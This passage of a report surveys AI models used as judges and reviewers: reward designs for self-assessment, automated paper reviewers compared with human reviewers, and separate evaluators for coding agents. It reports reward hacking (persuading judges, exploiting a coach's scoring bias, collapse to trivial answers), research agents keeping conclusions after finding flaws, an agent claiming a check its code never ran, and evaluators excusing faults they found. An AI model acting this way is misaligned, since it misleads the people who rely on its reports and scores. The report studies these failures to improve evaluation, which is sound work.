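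Combining the two kinds of reward involved a trade-off. On reading-comprehension tasks, the researchers supplemented an answer-key reward with a question about whether the text supported the answer. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test where the text contradicted common knowledge, but fell from 62.1% to 57.0% on held-out questions of the kind used in training.

### Rewarding the most common answer

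Some methods reward agreement instead of using grades. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose a model answers 12 half the time, 15 (the correct answer) 30% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. In a large sample, 12 will almost always win the vote. Training then makes 12 more common and 15 less common, so 12 wins the next vote by a larger margin. Eventually the model hardly ever answers 15, and its near-unanimous answers make it look confident. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would keep the probability of 12 from reaching 1, but that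 probability would still rise.

Majority voting can still raise average accuracy when the most common answer is usually right. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 63.6% to 67.8% after training with majority votes as the reward. Using the correct answers instead, with one standard training method, gave 67.4%. But with longer training, the majority-vote reward became unreliable and performance collapsed. In the extreme case, a model could earn the full reward by answering 0 to every problem.

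Zhang and colleagues proposed also rewarding the steps that lead to an answer. Their method favours solutions whose intermediate steps point early and steadily toward their own final answer, since correct solutions tended to have this pattern. It reached 68.2% and was more stable during training. But it still used no outside information, so an error the model made consistently could probably earn a high reward too.

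### Paying for accurate self-assessment

Shao and colleagues rewarded DeepSeekMath-V2 both for writing good proofs and for judging them accurately. The model wrote a proof, then an analysis of its faults and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A separately trained verifier also scored the proof. If the output had the right format, the reward was

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the verifier's score for the written analysis. The table shows the reward when the analysis gets full marks.

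| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For any given proof, the model's reward is highest when its own grade matches the verifier's. Improving a bad proof raises the reward more than grading it accurately does, so the reward gives little incentive to write poor proofs just to criticise them. The model gets the most reward by finding and fixing faults before it submits.

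However, the reward doesn't guarantee calibrated scores. Suppose the model estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of getting 1 from the verifier and a 40% chance of getting 0. The expected value of 1 − |s′ − s| is 0.6 if the model scores the proof 1, 0.5 if it scores it 0.5, and 0.4 if it scores it 0, so the model does best by giving it a 1. Over many such proofs, its average score would be 1 and the verifier's would be 0.6. A proper scoring rule, such as the squared penalty described earlier, would avoid this. The requirement for a sound analysis may discourage some of these overconfident scores.

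Human experts scored a sample of proofs, and the developers trained the verifier to match those scores. The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so the experts also scored its analyses, and the developers trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding these checks to the verifier's training raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the checking model.

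The developers later automated the labelling of new proofs. They ran many analyses of each proof, confirmed reported faults by majority vote, and sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones, and the developers report that they agreed well with expert judgments. By then, the verifier's training had already included a good deal of expert scoring.

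Experts also graded DeepSeekMath-V2's final contest proofs, and their grades are stronger evidence than the verifier's scores. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its proofs.

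These results show that one model can produce difficult work and judge it usefully after this kind of training. They come from the whole system, so they don't isolate the contribution of the self-assessment reward.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded a model's honesty separately from its answer. After answering, the model writes a confession, an account of whether it followed its instructions. The confession's reward depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the answer's reward, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a shortcut. A version of GPT-5 trained this way often admitted to misconduct that its answer had hidden. The method requires a judge that can recognise an incomplete confession, which may be difficult when the misconduct left little evidence.

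### A separate judge with calibrated scores

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems using a separate judge that didn't change during training. The judge was made by their own company and was about 15 times the size of the model being trained. Without access to the answer key, it estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Before training, they calibrated its estimates with Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

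The table shows accuracy on 500 held-out problems after 100 training steps.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Less well calibrated judge on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Random rewards produced almost no improvement in this experiment. They are a useful control because Qwen models have sometimes improved at mathematics even when the reward carried no information. Rentschler and Roberts's comparison lacked this control, so some of their early gain may have come from training itself.

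The calibrated judge's average reward showed no sign of inflation, staying 4 to 6 percentage points below true accuracy throughout training. But each reward was tested in only one run, and 100 steps may have been too few for a late collapse to appear.

It is also unclear how much calibration helped. The difference between the two judges' results could be due to chance. Training compared each answer only with other answers to the same problem, so a judge's general leniency cancels out. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones probably mattered more than its average score.

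The judge was less reliable on difficult problems. In another experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed and added partial credit for correct early steps. The judge's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. With partial credit included, correct answers earned an average of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0. The trained model solved 74.1% of the held-out problems and one trained with the answer key solved 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

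Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to calibrating the judge on answers of mixed difficulty and recommend recalibrating it with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. A builder would have to repeat the recalibration whenever training or new tasks substantially changed the mix of work.

### Coaches for teams of agents

With several agents, a single final reward doesn't show which agent caused a success or failure. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) used a larger model as a coach that scored every action by every agent from 0 to 10. In one pipeline, a data engineer prepared the data, a modeller trained a statistical model, and an analyst produced the predictions. The agents started from the same Qwen model, but each had its own weights.

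The coach received each agent's role, input and action, along with any output or error messages from the agent's tools. If the modeller couldn't open a file because the data engineer had never saved it, the coach was supposed to give the low score to the data engineer. Training also credited each action with the scores of later actions, so an agent benefited from making the next agent's job easier.

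The coach based its scores partly on tool outputs, which showed whether code had run and files existed. An agent can't change those facts just by describing its work well. On the data tasks, the coach also received measures of the predictions' true accuracy, but only when it scored the analyst's last action. For most actions by the other two agents, it had to judge whether the step was sensible, with tool outputs as the main check.

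On competition mathematics, a similar team of three Qwen3-4B agents improved from 49.2% to 66.7% on one problem set and from 78.1% to 85.9% on an easier one. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from a single training run and the researchers reported the best checkpoint for each set.

The results on data tasks were less stable. The table gives the number of successful runs at three points in training.

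| Type of task | Start | After 11 passes through the training tasks | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (16 runs) | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Regression, or predicting a number (8 runs) | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The coach had consistently scored regression work 0.5 to 1.8 points higher, depending on the agent and the stage of training. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents specialised in regression to exploit this difference. The training method could cause this specialisation because it compared rewards across the whole batch. If typical regression work gets a 6 and typical classification work gets a 5, the average is 5.5, so training reinforces typical regression work and discourages typical classification work. Comparing scores only within the same type of task would remove this effect.

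The evidence for the drift is weak, since classification had only two fewer successful runs. But the data engineer's average score rose from 5.1 to 5.6 over the same period, while the team's total successes fell from 16 to 14. A builder who watched only that score would have thought the data engineer was improving.

### What anchored the successful rewards

Using a separate judge doesn't explain why some experiments succeeded and others failed. Zhou's model learned to persuade judges from other developers, and Rentschler and Roberts's model collapsed even with a panel of four judges. DeepSeekMath-V2 succeeded with a verifier closely related to the model it trained, as the developers started the proof writer from the verifier's weights in each round.

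The clearest evidence comes from experiments that changed only the reward. Inflation grew when Africa and Ting let the grade set the reward, and it disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. In Rentschler and Roberts's runs, showing the evaluator 1% of the answers was enough to prevent a collapse. In each case, the better reward depended at least partly on something the model couldn't change by writing more persuasively.

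That information doesn't always have to come from people. Zhou's judge supplied it by solving each problem before seeing the submitted answer, and the coach got some of it from tool outputs. But these methods only work for problems the judge can solve or the tools can test. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so Shao and colleagues needed expert scores for both the proofs and the criticism of them. A market summary would probably need expert scores too, and experts may agree less about what makes a summary good than about whether a proof is valid.

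## Reviewer agents in automated research, checked against human reviewers

Research papers have no answer key. In an automated research system, agents propose an idea, run experiments and write a paper, and then a model scores the paper using a conference's review form. The system may use the score to rank drafts or decide what to revise, and its developers may cite it as evidence that the system works. Human reviewers have also scored some of these papers, often much lower than the model did.

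### How the systems use scores

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents with roles such as "PhD" and "postdoc" take a person's research idea, plan the study, write the code and draft the paper. During coding, a model rates each program from 0 to 1 for how well the code and its output match the plan, and the system keeps the highest-scoring programs. A reviewer agent then scores drafts of the paper using the review form from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. At the end, three reviewer agents assess the paper, and the PhD agent decides whether to finish or return to an earlier stage.

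*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which works in a similar way but also proposes its own ideas. OpenAI's o4-mini reviews each finished paper five times, then acts as the area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the reviews and makes a decision.

The developers also use this reviewer to compare versions of their system. They report that its papers improve with newer base models and with more computing power, but they measure this improvement by the reviewer's scores. If newer models write more persuasively, part of the apparent improvement could be score inflation.

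### Fifteen papers from Agent Laboratory

Schmidgall and colleagues gave their system five research questions, such as whether word order affects how language models answer multiple-choice tests. They ran each question with GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, which produced 15 papers without human help. Ten volunteer PhD students each reviewed three papers, so each paper received about two reviews.

| Criterion | Automated reviewer | PhD students |
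|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Presentation (out of 4) | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The automated reviewer's overall score was 2.3 points higher than the students'. Its score was slightly above the average of about 5.9 for papers accepted at NeurIPS, while the students' score was far below it. Among the narrower criteria, the gap was largest for clarity. A reviewer can judge clarity from the text alone, so a lack of information about the experiments doesn't explain that gap.

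Schmidgall and colleagues found that the human scores did not predict the automated ones, so subtracting 2.3 points from every score wouldn't solve the problem. The average scores put the three models in opposite orders. The students gave GPT-4o's papers 3.5, o1-mini's 3.8 and o1-preview's 4.0, while the automated reviewer gave them 6.2, 6.0 and 5.9. With only about ten human reviews per model, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the automated reviewer could identify the better papers.

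The gap can't be attributed to leniency alone, because the reviewer had guided the drafts it scored, and selection and revision may have added to the inflation. The students may also have been harsher than usual. They reviewed no human-written papers for comparison, and they presumably knew that a machine had written these, because they answered a survey question about how useful a tool that could generate the report would be.

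### Agreement with conference decisions

Yamada and colleagues tested their reviewer on human-written papers, and it did about as well as human reviewers. They used 1,000 papers submitted between 2017 and 2024 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its decisions. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

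The figure for human reviewers comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees separately judged about 10% of the submissions. The reviewer agent was also tested on papers from 2025, whose decisions could not have been in o4-mini's training data.

| Who decided | Accepted papers they accepted | Rejected papers they rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 48% | 83% | 66% |
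| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The human committee and the automated reviewer have similar balanced accuracy but make nearly opposite errors. The human committee rejected about half of the good papers and accepted few of the bad ones. The automated reviewer accepted most of the good papers but also about half of the bad ones, and accepting bad papers is the error that matters most when a system grades its own work.

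Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 10 of them deserve acceptance. At the 2017–2024 rates, the automated reviewer would accept 8 of those 10 and about 41 of the other 90, so only 17% of the papers it accepted would deserve it. The human committee would accept about 20 papers, and 24% of those would deserve it. Yamada and colleagues caution that the comparison is not exact because the human and automated rates come from different conferences.

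A reviewer can pass this kind of test and still greatly overrate a system's own papers. An earlier version of the AI Scientist's reviewer was 65% accurate on 500 ICLR papers, compared with 66% for people. Schmidgall and colleagues adapted that version, and their adapted reviewer overrated the Agent Laboratory papers by 2.3 points.

One possible reason is that the two sets of papers differ. In papers written by people, fluent writing and a full set of standard experiments may often accompany good research. A reviewer that relies on such features would then agree fairly well with human decisions. But a language model can add these features to every paper, whatever the quality of the research.

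The other reason is that agreement on decisions doesn't require accurate scores. Suppose people give half of the papers a 4 and reject them, and give the other half a 6 and accept them. A model gives the first group a 7 and the second an 8. If it accepts papers that score at least 8, it matches every human decision, although its scores are 2.5 points too high on average.

Yamada and colleagues also sent three of the AI Scientist's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance. The researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions, compared with 70% at the workshop.

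This test was fairer than a review from inside the system, but it can't show how much the internal reviewer inflates scores. Three papers are too few, and the researchers had chosen them by hand for working code, correct formatting and fit with the workshop's topic.

### Leniency toward weak papers by people

Model reviewers often overrate weak papers written by people by about as much as they overrate Agent Laboratory's papers, so the high scores for Agent Laboratory's papers may not reflect a bias toward machine-written text.

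Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Although they told it to be critical and gave it an example paper for each possible score, its scores averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. It scored ICLR papers that humans rated about 3.5 higher by 2.48 points, and those that humans rated about 7.5 lower by 0.34 points. It gave 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected at least a 5, a score that 95% of the papers accepted for poster presentation had reached with human reviewers.

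Part of the difference between weak and strong papers would appear even with an unbiased reviewer. Human scores are partly luck, so papers with very low scores tend to be slightly better than they look, and papers with very high scores slightly worse. But this effect should roughly cancel out over a set of papers, so it can't easily explain the average inflation of 1.16 points.

GPT-5-mini overrated weak human-written papers by about as much as the automated reviewer overrated Agent Laboratory's papers, which it scored 2.3 points above the human rating of 3.8. The models and the human reviewers differed, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, leniency toward weak papers, whoever wrote them, would be enough to explain the Agent Laboratory result without any favouritism toward machine-written text.

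Open models showed the same pattern more strongly. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025), nine models reviewed the full text of human-written papers and gave average scores between about 7.6 and 9.0. Their average error was about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that human reviewers had rated 3 or lower, but about 0.6 to 1.0 points on papers rated 7 or higher.

A model can have a small error on strong papers just by scoring every paper high, so the small error doesn't show that the models recognised good work. A reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would have no error on a paper that deserved an 8 but would be off by 6 points on one that deserved a 2. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares reviewers' scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers. On average, human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.53 points higher than the rejected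 ones, and GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher. Llama and Qwen gave both groups nearly the same scores, averaging 7.9, whereas the human average was 4.3.

The written reviews can be just as uniform. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) counted the scientific terms in each review's "weaknesses" section as a rough measure of how much it criticised. For ICLR 2025 papers, human reviewers used 50% more of these terms for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o used only 5.7% more. In an agent pipeline, such uniform reviews would give the writer little guidance on the drafts that need it most.

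Stricter instructions lower the scores but may not change many decisions. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as a tough evaluator, the share of papers that got an 8 fell from 50% to 7%. But most papers then got a 6, and 93% still scored at least 5, down from 97%.

Some current models are less lenient. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports on three models' reviews of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Gemini was generally more generous, but the OpenAI and Claude models scored rejected papers much as human reviewers did and were stricter than them on the papers chosen for talks.

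### Favour toward machine-written papers

Testing for favouritism requires the same model to review comparable papers by people and by machines. Li and colleagues tried this in the *LLM-REVal* simulation. They took 100 ICLR papers by people and had two DeepSeek models write a matching paper from each one's keywords. The writing system predicted results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped the predicted improvements at those in the matching human paper. Three newer models then reviewed both sets.

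| Reviewer | Papers by people | Machine-written papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 0.14 |

The human-written papers had averaged about 5.41 at ICLR, so GPT-5.5 hardly inflated their scores, yet it scored the machine-written papers a third of a point higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a smaller difference than GPT-5.5, although it comes from the same developer as the models that wrote those papers. Bias toward a model's own family therefore can't be the main explanation.

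To check whether the machine-written papers were actually better, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the reviewers had most favoured the machine-written paper, by about 0.8 points on average. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who had written them, and two people judged each pair. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgments (56.7%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties.

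People often disagreed with the reviewers on the pairs where the reviewers most favoured machine-written papers, but these results don't establish that people generally prefer the human papers. Even if the judgments were independent, a split of 17 to 10 or wider would occur by chance about one time in four. Selecting the pairs with the largest gaps also tends to select the reviewers' largest errors, just as the highest-scored of several drafts tends to be overrated. The results therefore don't establish how often people would disagree with the reviewers across all 100 pairs.

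Li and colleagues also had a model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the results the same. After it had rewritten 40% of the text, the average review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a similar finding by Baumann and colleagues that automated, mostly stylistic rewrites of 60 papers raised their scores. Part of these increases may be deserved, since the rewrites may have made the papers clearer.

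The reviewer agents also scored papers about failures or risks of AI models 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even though human reviewers had given both groups the same scores. A research agent that revises its work to satisfy such a reviewer might learn to play down negative results. Filtering papers with such a reviewer might also discard some of a system's better work, since the AI Scientist's one successful workshop paper reported a negative result.

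Another human check of machine-written papers found much less inflation. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system for bioinformatics research. One person gave five of the system's papers an average of 7.0 out of 10, and the model reviewer gave them 7.39. One reader's scores for five papers are weak evidence that the problem has gone away. The reader also noted missing figures and fabricated or empty citations in the two lowest-scoring papers, so even the human average may not mean that the papers were sound.

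### Validation that an agent produces for itself

Research agents can also produce their own favourable evidence before any reviewer sees the paper. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks to each of eight combinations of language model and agent software, for a total of 800 runs. In the last stage of each run, the agent reviewed its own report. A separate judge agent then examined the report, code, data and logs for 45 kinds of failure.

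In one run, an agent using the model GLM-5.2 studied whether students' plans for an ideal city could reveal misconceptions about urban geography. It wrote a simulation and chose how strongly the misconceptions would affect the plans. It then trained a classifier to detect the misconceptions in the simulated data and got an AUROC of about 0.71. That number depends on the strength the agent chose, so it doesn't show that the method would work on real students' plans. In its self-review, the agent wrote that "the model can always 'win' and never refutes itself", but in its conclusion it presented the 0.71 as evidence that the method could help in classrooms.

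Fei and colleagues call this case borderline. They list it under exploiting automated scores, a category they found only once in 800 runs. They say no agent deliberately gamed a model judge, since the agents never saw its criteria. They also note that the case overlaps with circular validation, such as testing a model on data it generated. The judge found circular validation or a similar shortcut in 69% of runs.

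In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw during its self-review but left the conclusion unchanged. One agent reported that a simple model had forecast a building's energy demand with 22.4% less error than a neural network. The network was barely better than guessing the average every time. The agent called its headline finding "uninterpretable" in its self-review but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

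A more perceptive reviewer wouldn't help in such a run, because the agent had already identified the problem but nothing in the system required it to fix the problem or withdraw the claim.

The percentages may be too high. Fei and colleagues instructed the judge to report 25 to 40 issues per run, which could lead it to include doubtful ones. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on 50 runs, but the researchers are less confident in labels that require judging the agent's reasoning, including the one for uncorrected flaws.

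Access to the agent's files helped the reviewer find failures. One agent reported cross-checking 44 items from historical texts, but its code had never done so. A model grader that didn't compare the report with the code gave this run full marks. On the 50 runs with expert labels, the judge agent with access to the files found 80.7% of the failures that the experts had found, while a model that read only the transcript in a single call found 63.5%. The judge agent also had a more detailed procedure, so the files may not account for the whole improvement.

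### Disagreement among human reviewers

Human ratings are a noisy standard. In the NeurIPS experiment that Yamada and colleagues used, one committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted. Zhu and colleagues cite a figure of about 57% from a NeurIPS experiment. If a model accepts a paper that one committee rejected, another committee might well have accepted it too.

This noise matters much less when many reviews are averaged. Human scores in the ICLR sample from *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which includes real differences between papers. If the scores for Agent Laboratory's papers varied as much, the average of 30 independent reviews would have a standard error of about 0.35 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 2.3. The average of two reviews of one paper would have a standard error of about 1.3. The human ratings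 can show that the automated reviewer was too generous overall, but not reliably which papers it overrated.

More reviews would reduce the noise but not a bias the reviewers share. Separating leniency from favour toward machine-written text would require the same people to score both human-written and machine-written papers without knowing which were which, and the model to score the same papers. *LLM-REVal* had matched papers and hidden authorship, but it collected new human judgments on only 15 pairs, selected for their large gaps.

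Human readers also can't tell from a paper whether its experiments took place. Someone has to inspect the logs or rerun the code. Every machine-written paper in the *LLM-REVal* pairs contained invented results, yet the people who compared the pairs preferred the machine-written paper in a third of their judgments.

A high human score isn't the only sign of good research. Akella and colleagues found that model scores were only weakly related to human scores and more closely related to how often other researchers later cited a paper. Citations depend on a topic's popularity as well as a paper's quality, so this doesn't show that the models judged papers better than the reviewers did. Some of the disagreement with human reviewers may reflect a different standard, but that wouldn't explain why so many rejected papers scored well.

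A reviewer agent's comments may be more useful than its scores, because a writer agent can check a specific complaint against the code or a source before acting on it but has no comparable way to check a score. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers, which could read each paper's code and search the literature, raised important issues more often than the paper's best human reviewer, but their comments were less often correct.

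## Builders' reports and session logs from coding agents

People who build coding agents, or who study logs of developers using them, see how self-review works in long projects. Their evidence is less controlled than experimental evidence, but it shows problems that scores alone can hide. For example, a reviewer may find a fault and approve the work anyway, or an agent may report a check it never ran.

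### Anthropic's separate evaluator

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran describes trying to get Claude to design web pages and build whole applications without human help. Agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have found it obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where there is no definitive test of whether a page looks good.

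Rajasekaran therefore gave the grading to a separate agent. This alone didn't remove the leniency, because the evaluator was still a language model and tended to be generous to model-written work. But it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

For web pages, the evaluator scored four criteria:

- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
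- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates and stock patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** whether basics such as spacing and contrast are sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can find the main actions and complete their tasks.

Rajasekaran gave design quality and originality more weight because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, so that its grades would match Rajasekaran's preferences. Before scoring a page, the evaluator opened it in a browser, clicked through it and took screenshots. The generator then either refined the page or started again in a new style. This cycle ran for 5 to 15 rounds.

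The scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first versions, made before any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from telling the generator what good design meant rather than from grading its work.

### Agreeing on "done" before coding

For applications, a planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator then built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for the sprint covering a game's level editor had 27 criteria.

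After each sprint, the evaluator tested the application against the contract and scored its product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below the minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

A written contract should make it harder for the evaluator to lower its standard to fit the finished work. But it can't include a requirement that both agents overlook, which is a real risk when they run the same model. AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), an account of a talk by two other Anthropic employees, adds that the evaluator objected to weak tests and missing edge cases while negotiating the contract.

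### Checking work by running it

The evaluator used each application as a person would and also checked the server's responses and the database. The table shows three faults it found in a program for making retro video games.

| Requirement | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with tiles | Tiles appeared only where the drag started and ended |
| Users can delete the starting points of game characters | The delete key needed two settings, but clicking a starting point set only one |
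| Users can reorder animation frames | The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

According to AI Engineer, the code with the third fault had passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. The reviewers in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues could read code but not run it, so they could not find faults by testing.

An evaluator that runs a program can find only the faults it can trigger and perceive. In a later project, Claude built a music production program and could operate its controls but couldn't hear the result. The people who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

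Working code can also fall short in ways that tests don't measure. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that developers couldn't easily use as it was, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality.

### Faults found and then excused

In early runs, Claude was a poor tester. It found real problems, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so subtler bugs often got through.

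To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from Rajasekaran's own, and changed its instructions. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

An evaluator that gets better at finding bugs can still excuse them. Fei and colleagues found a similar problem in research agents, most of which identified a serious flaw in their own report but left the conclusion unchanged. Minimum scores only partly solve this, because an evaluator can excuse a fault by giving a generous score. A stricter rule would fail the work whenever it misses any criterion in the contract, however minor the evaluator considers the fault.

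### Time, cost and stronger models

Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to a single agent and to the full system, both running Claude Opus 4.5.

| System | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

In the single agent's program, game characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. Rajasekaran could play a game in the full system's version, although a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

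This comparison can't isolate the evaluator's contribution. The full system also had a planner, which specified 16 features over ten sprints, and cost more than 20 times as much to run. A single agent with the same plan and budget might also have produced a working game.

The costs of the music program show more clearly what the evaluator added. Rajasekaran built the program with Claude Opus 4.6 and a simpler system. This system had no sprints, and the evaluator tested the whole program after each round of building.

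| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| Three evaluations | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Two further rounds of building | 1 hour 13 minutes | $42.77 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The evaluations made up 8% of the cost, and the development work that followed them another 34%. The first evaluation found that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline. The second found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

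With Opus 4.6, the generator could reliably handle more tasks on its own, so the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on those tasks. It still helped on work near the limit of the generator's ability. This is to be expected, because an evaluator can improve only work that has faults, and a stronger generator leaves fewer of them. An evaluator that is worth running with one model can therefore stop being worthwhile with the next.

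The report is good evidence that these failures occur, but weak evidence about how well the remedies work. It describes one author's experience at the company that makes the model, with few runs and several components changed at once. Rajasekaran both tuned the evaluator and judged the results, and didn't measure how much the tuning reduced inflation. An early, drastic simplification of the system made the results worse and didn't show which components mattered. Rajasekaran then removed components one at a time but gives no measurements of their separate effects.

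### Graders that reject correct work

Making an evaluator more sceptical can also make it less accurate. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) tested automatic graders on 153 data-analysis tasks, each with one correct number. The agents' answers came with code, intermediate results and commentary, so a grader first had to find the intended answer. A person read every transcript and judged 72 answers correct and 81 incorrect.

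Zheng and Hsu tried a strict grader that compared numbers in the output with the answer key. They used it with a simple program that took the last number, and with a better one that looked for the passage most relevant to the question. A more lenient process sent every answer the strict grader rejected to a language model, which worked out the intended answer and compared it with the key.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted (of 72) | Wrong answers accepted (of 81) | Reported success rate |
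|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, last number | 19 | 0 | 12% |
| Strict, most relevant passage | 62 | 0 | 41% |
| Lenient | 70 | 0 | 46% |
| Person | 72 | 0 | 47% |

The strictest arrangement understated the true success rate by 35 percentage points. Its strictness had no benefit, because none of the graders accepted a wrong answer. Most of its mistakes came from looking at the wrong number, not from applying too high a standard.

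The format of the answers also mattered. For these results, the agent received up to two follow-up messages asking for just one number. Without those messages, the lenient process accepted only 25 answers. It usually rejected the others because the language model couldn't find a clear answer in the agent's first response.

These graders approved no wrong answers, but they had an answer key, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer without one would do as well. There were also only 81 wrong answers, so a grader that approves up to about 4% of wrong answers could plausibly have approved none by chance. The person who labelled the answers had seen the automatic grades, which may have influenced some labels.

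A builder tuning a reviewer has reason to count mistaken rejections as well as mistaken approvals. Rajasekaran doesn't report how often the tuned evaluator rejected good work. A mistaken rejection can add a round, and the writer may also damage sound work when told to revise it, as Kim found with tables.

### False reports and inflated scores

Coding agents usually finish with a written report instead of a score. A false report and an inflated score can both make a user trust the work too much, but they are different errors.

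Suppose the market-summary reviewer reads the sources behind all eight links in a draft, reports that it did so, and gives the draft an 8, while a careful editor gives it a 6. The score is inflated, but the reviewer has described its work truthfully. If it opens only three links and reports that it checked all eight, the report is false, even if the draft deserves an 8.

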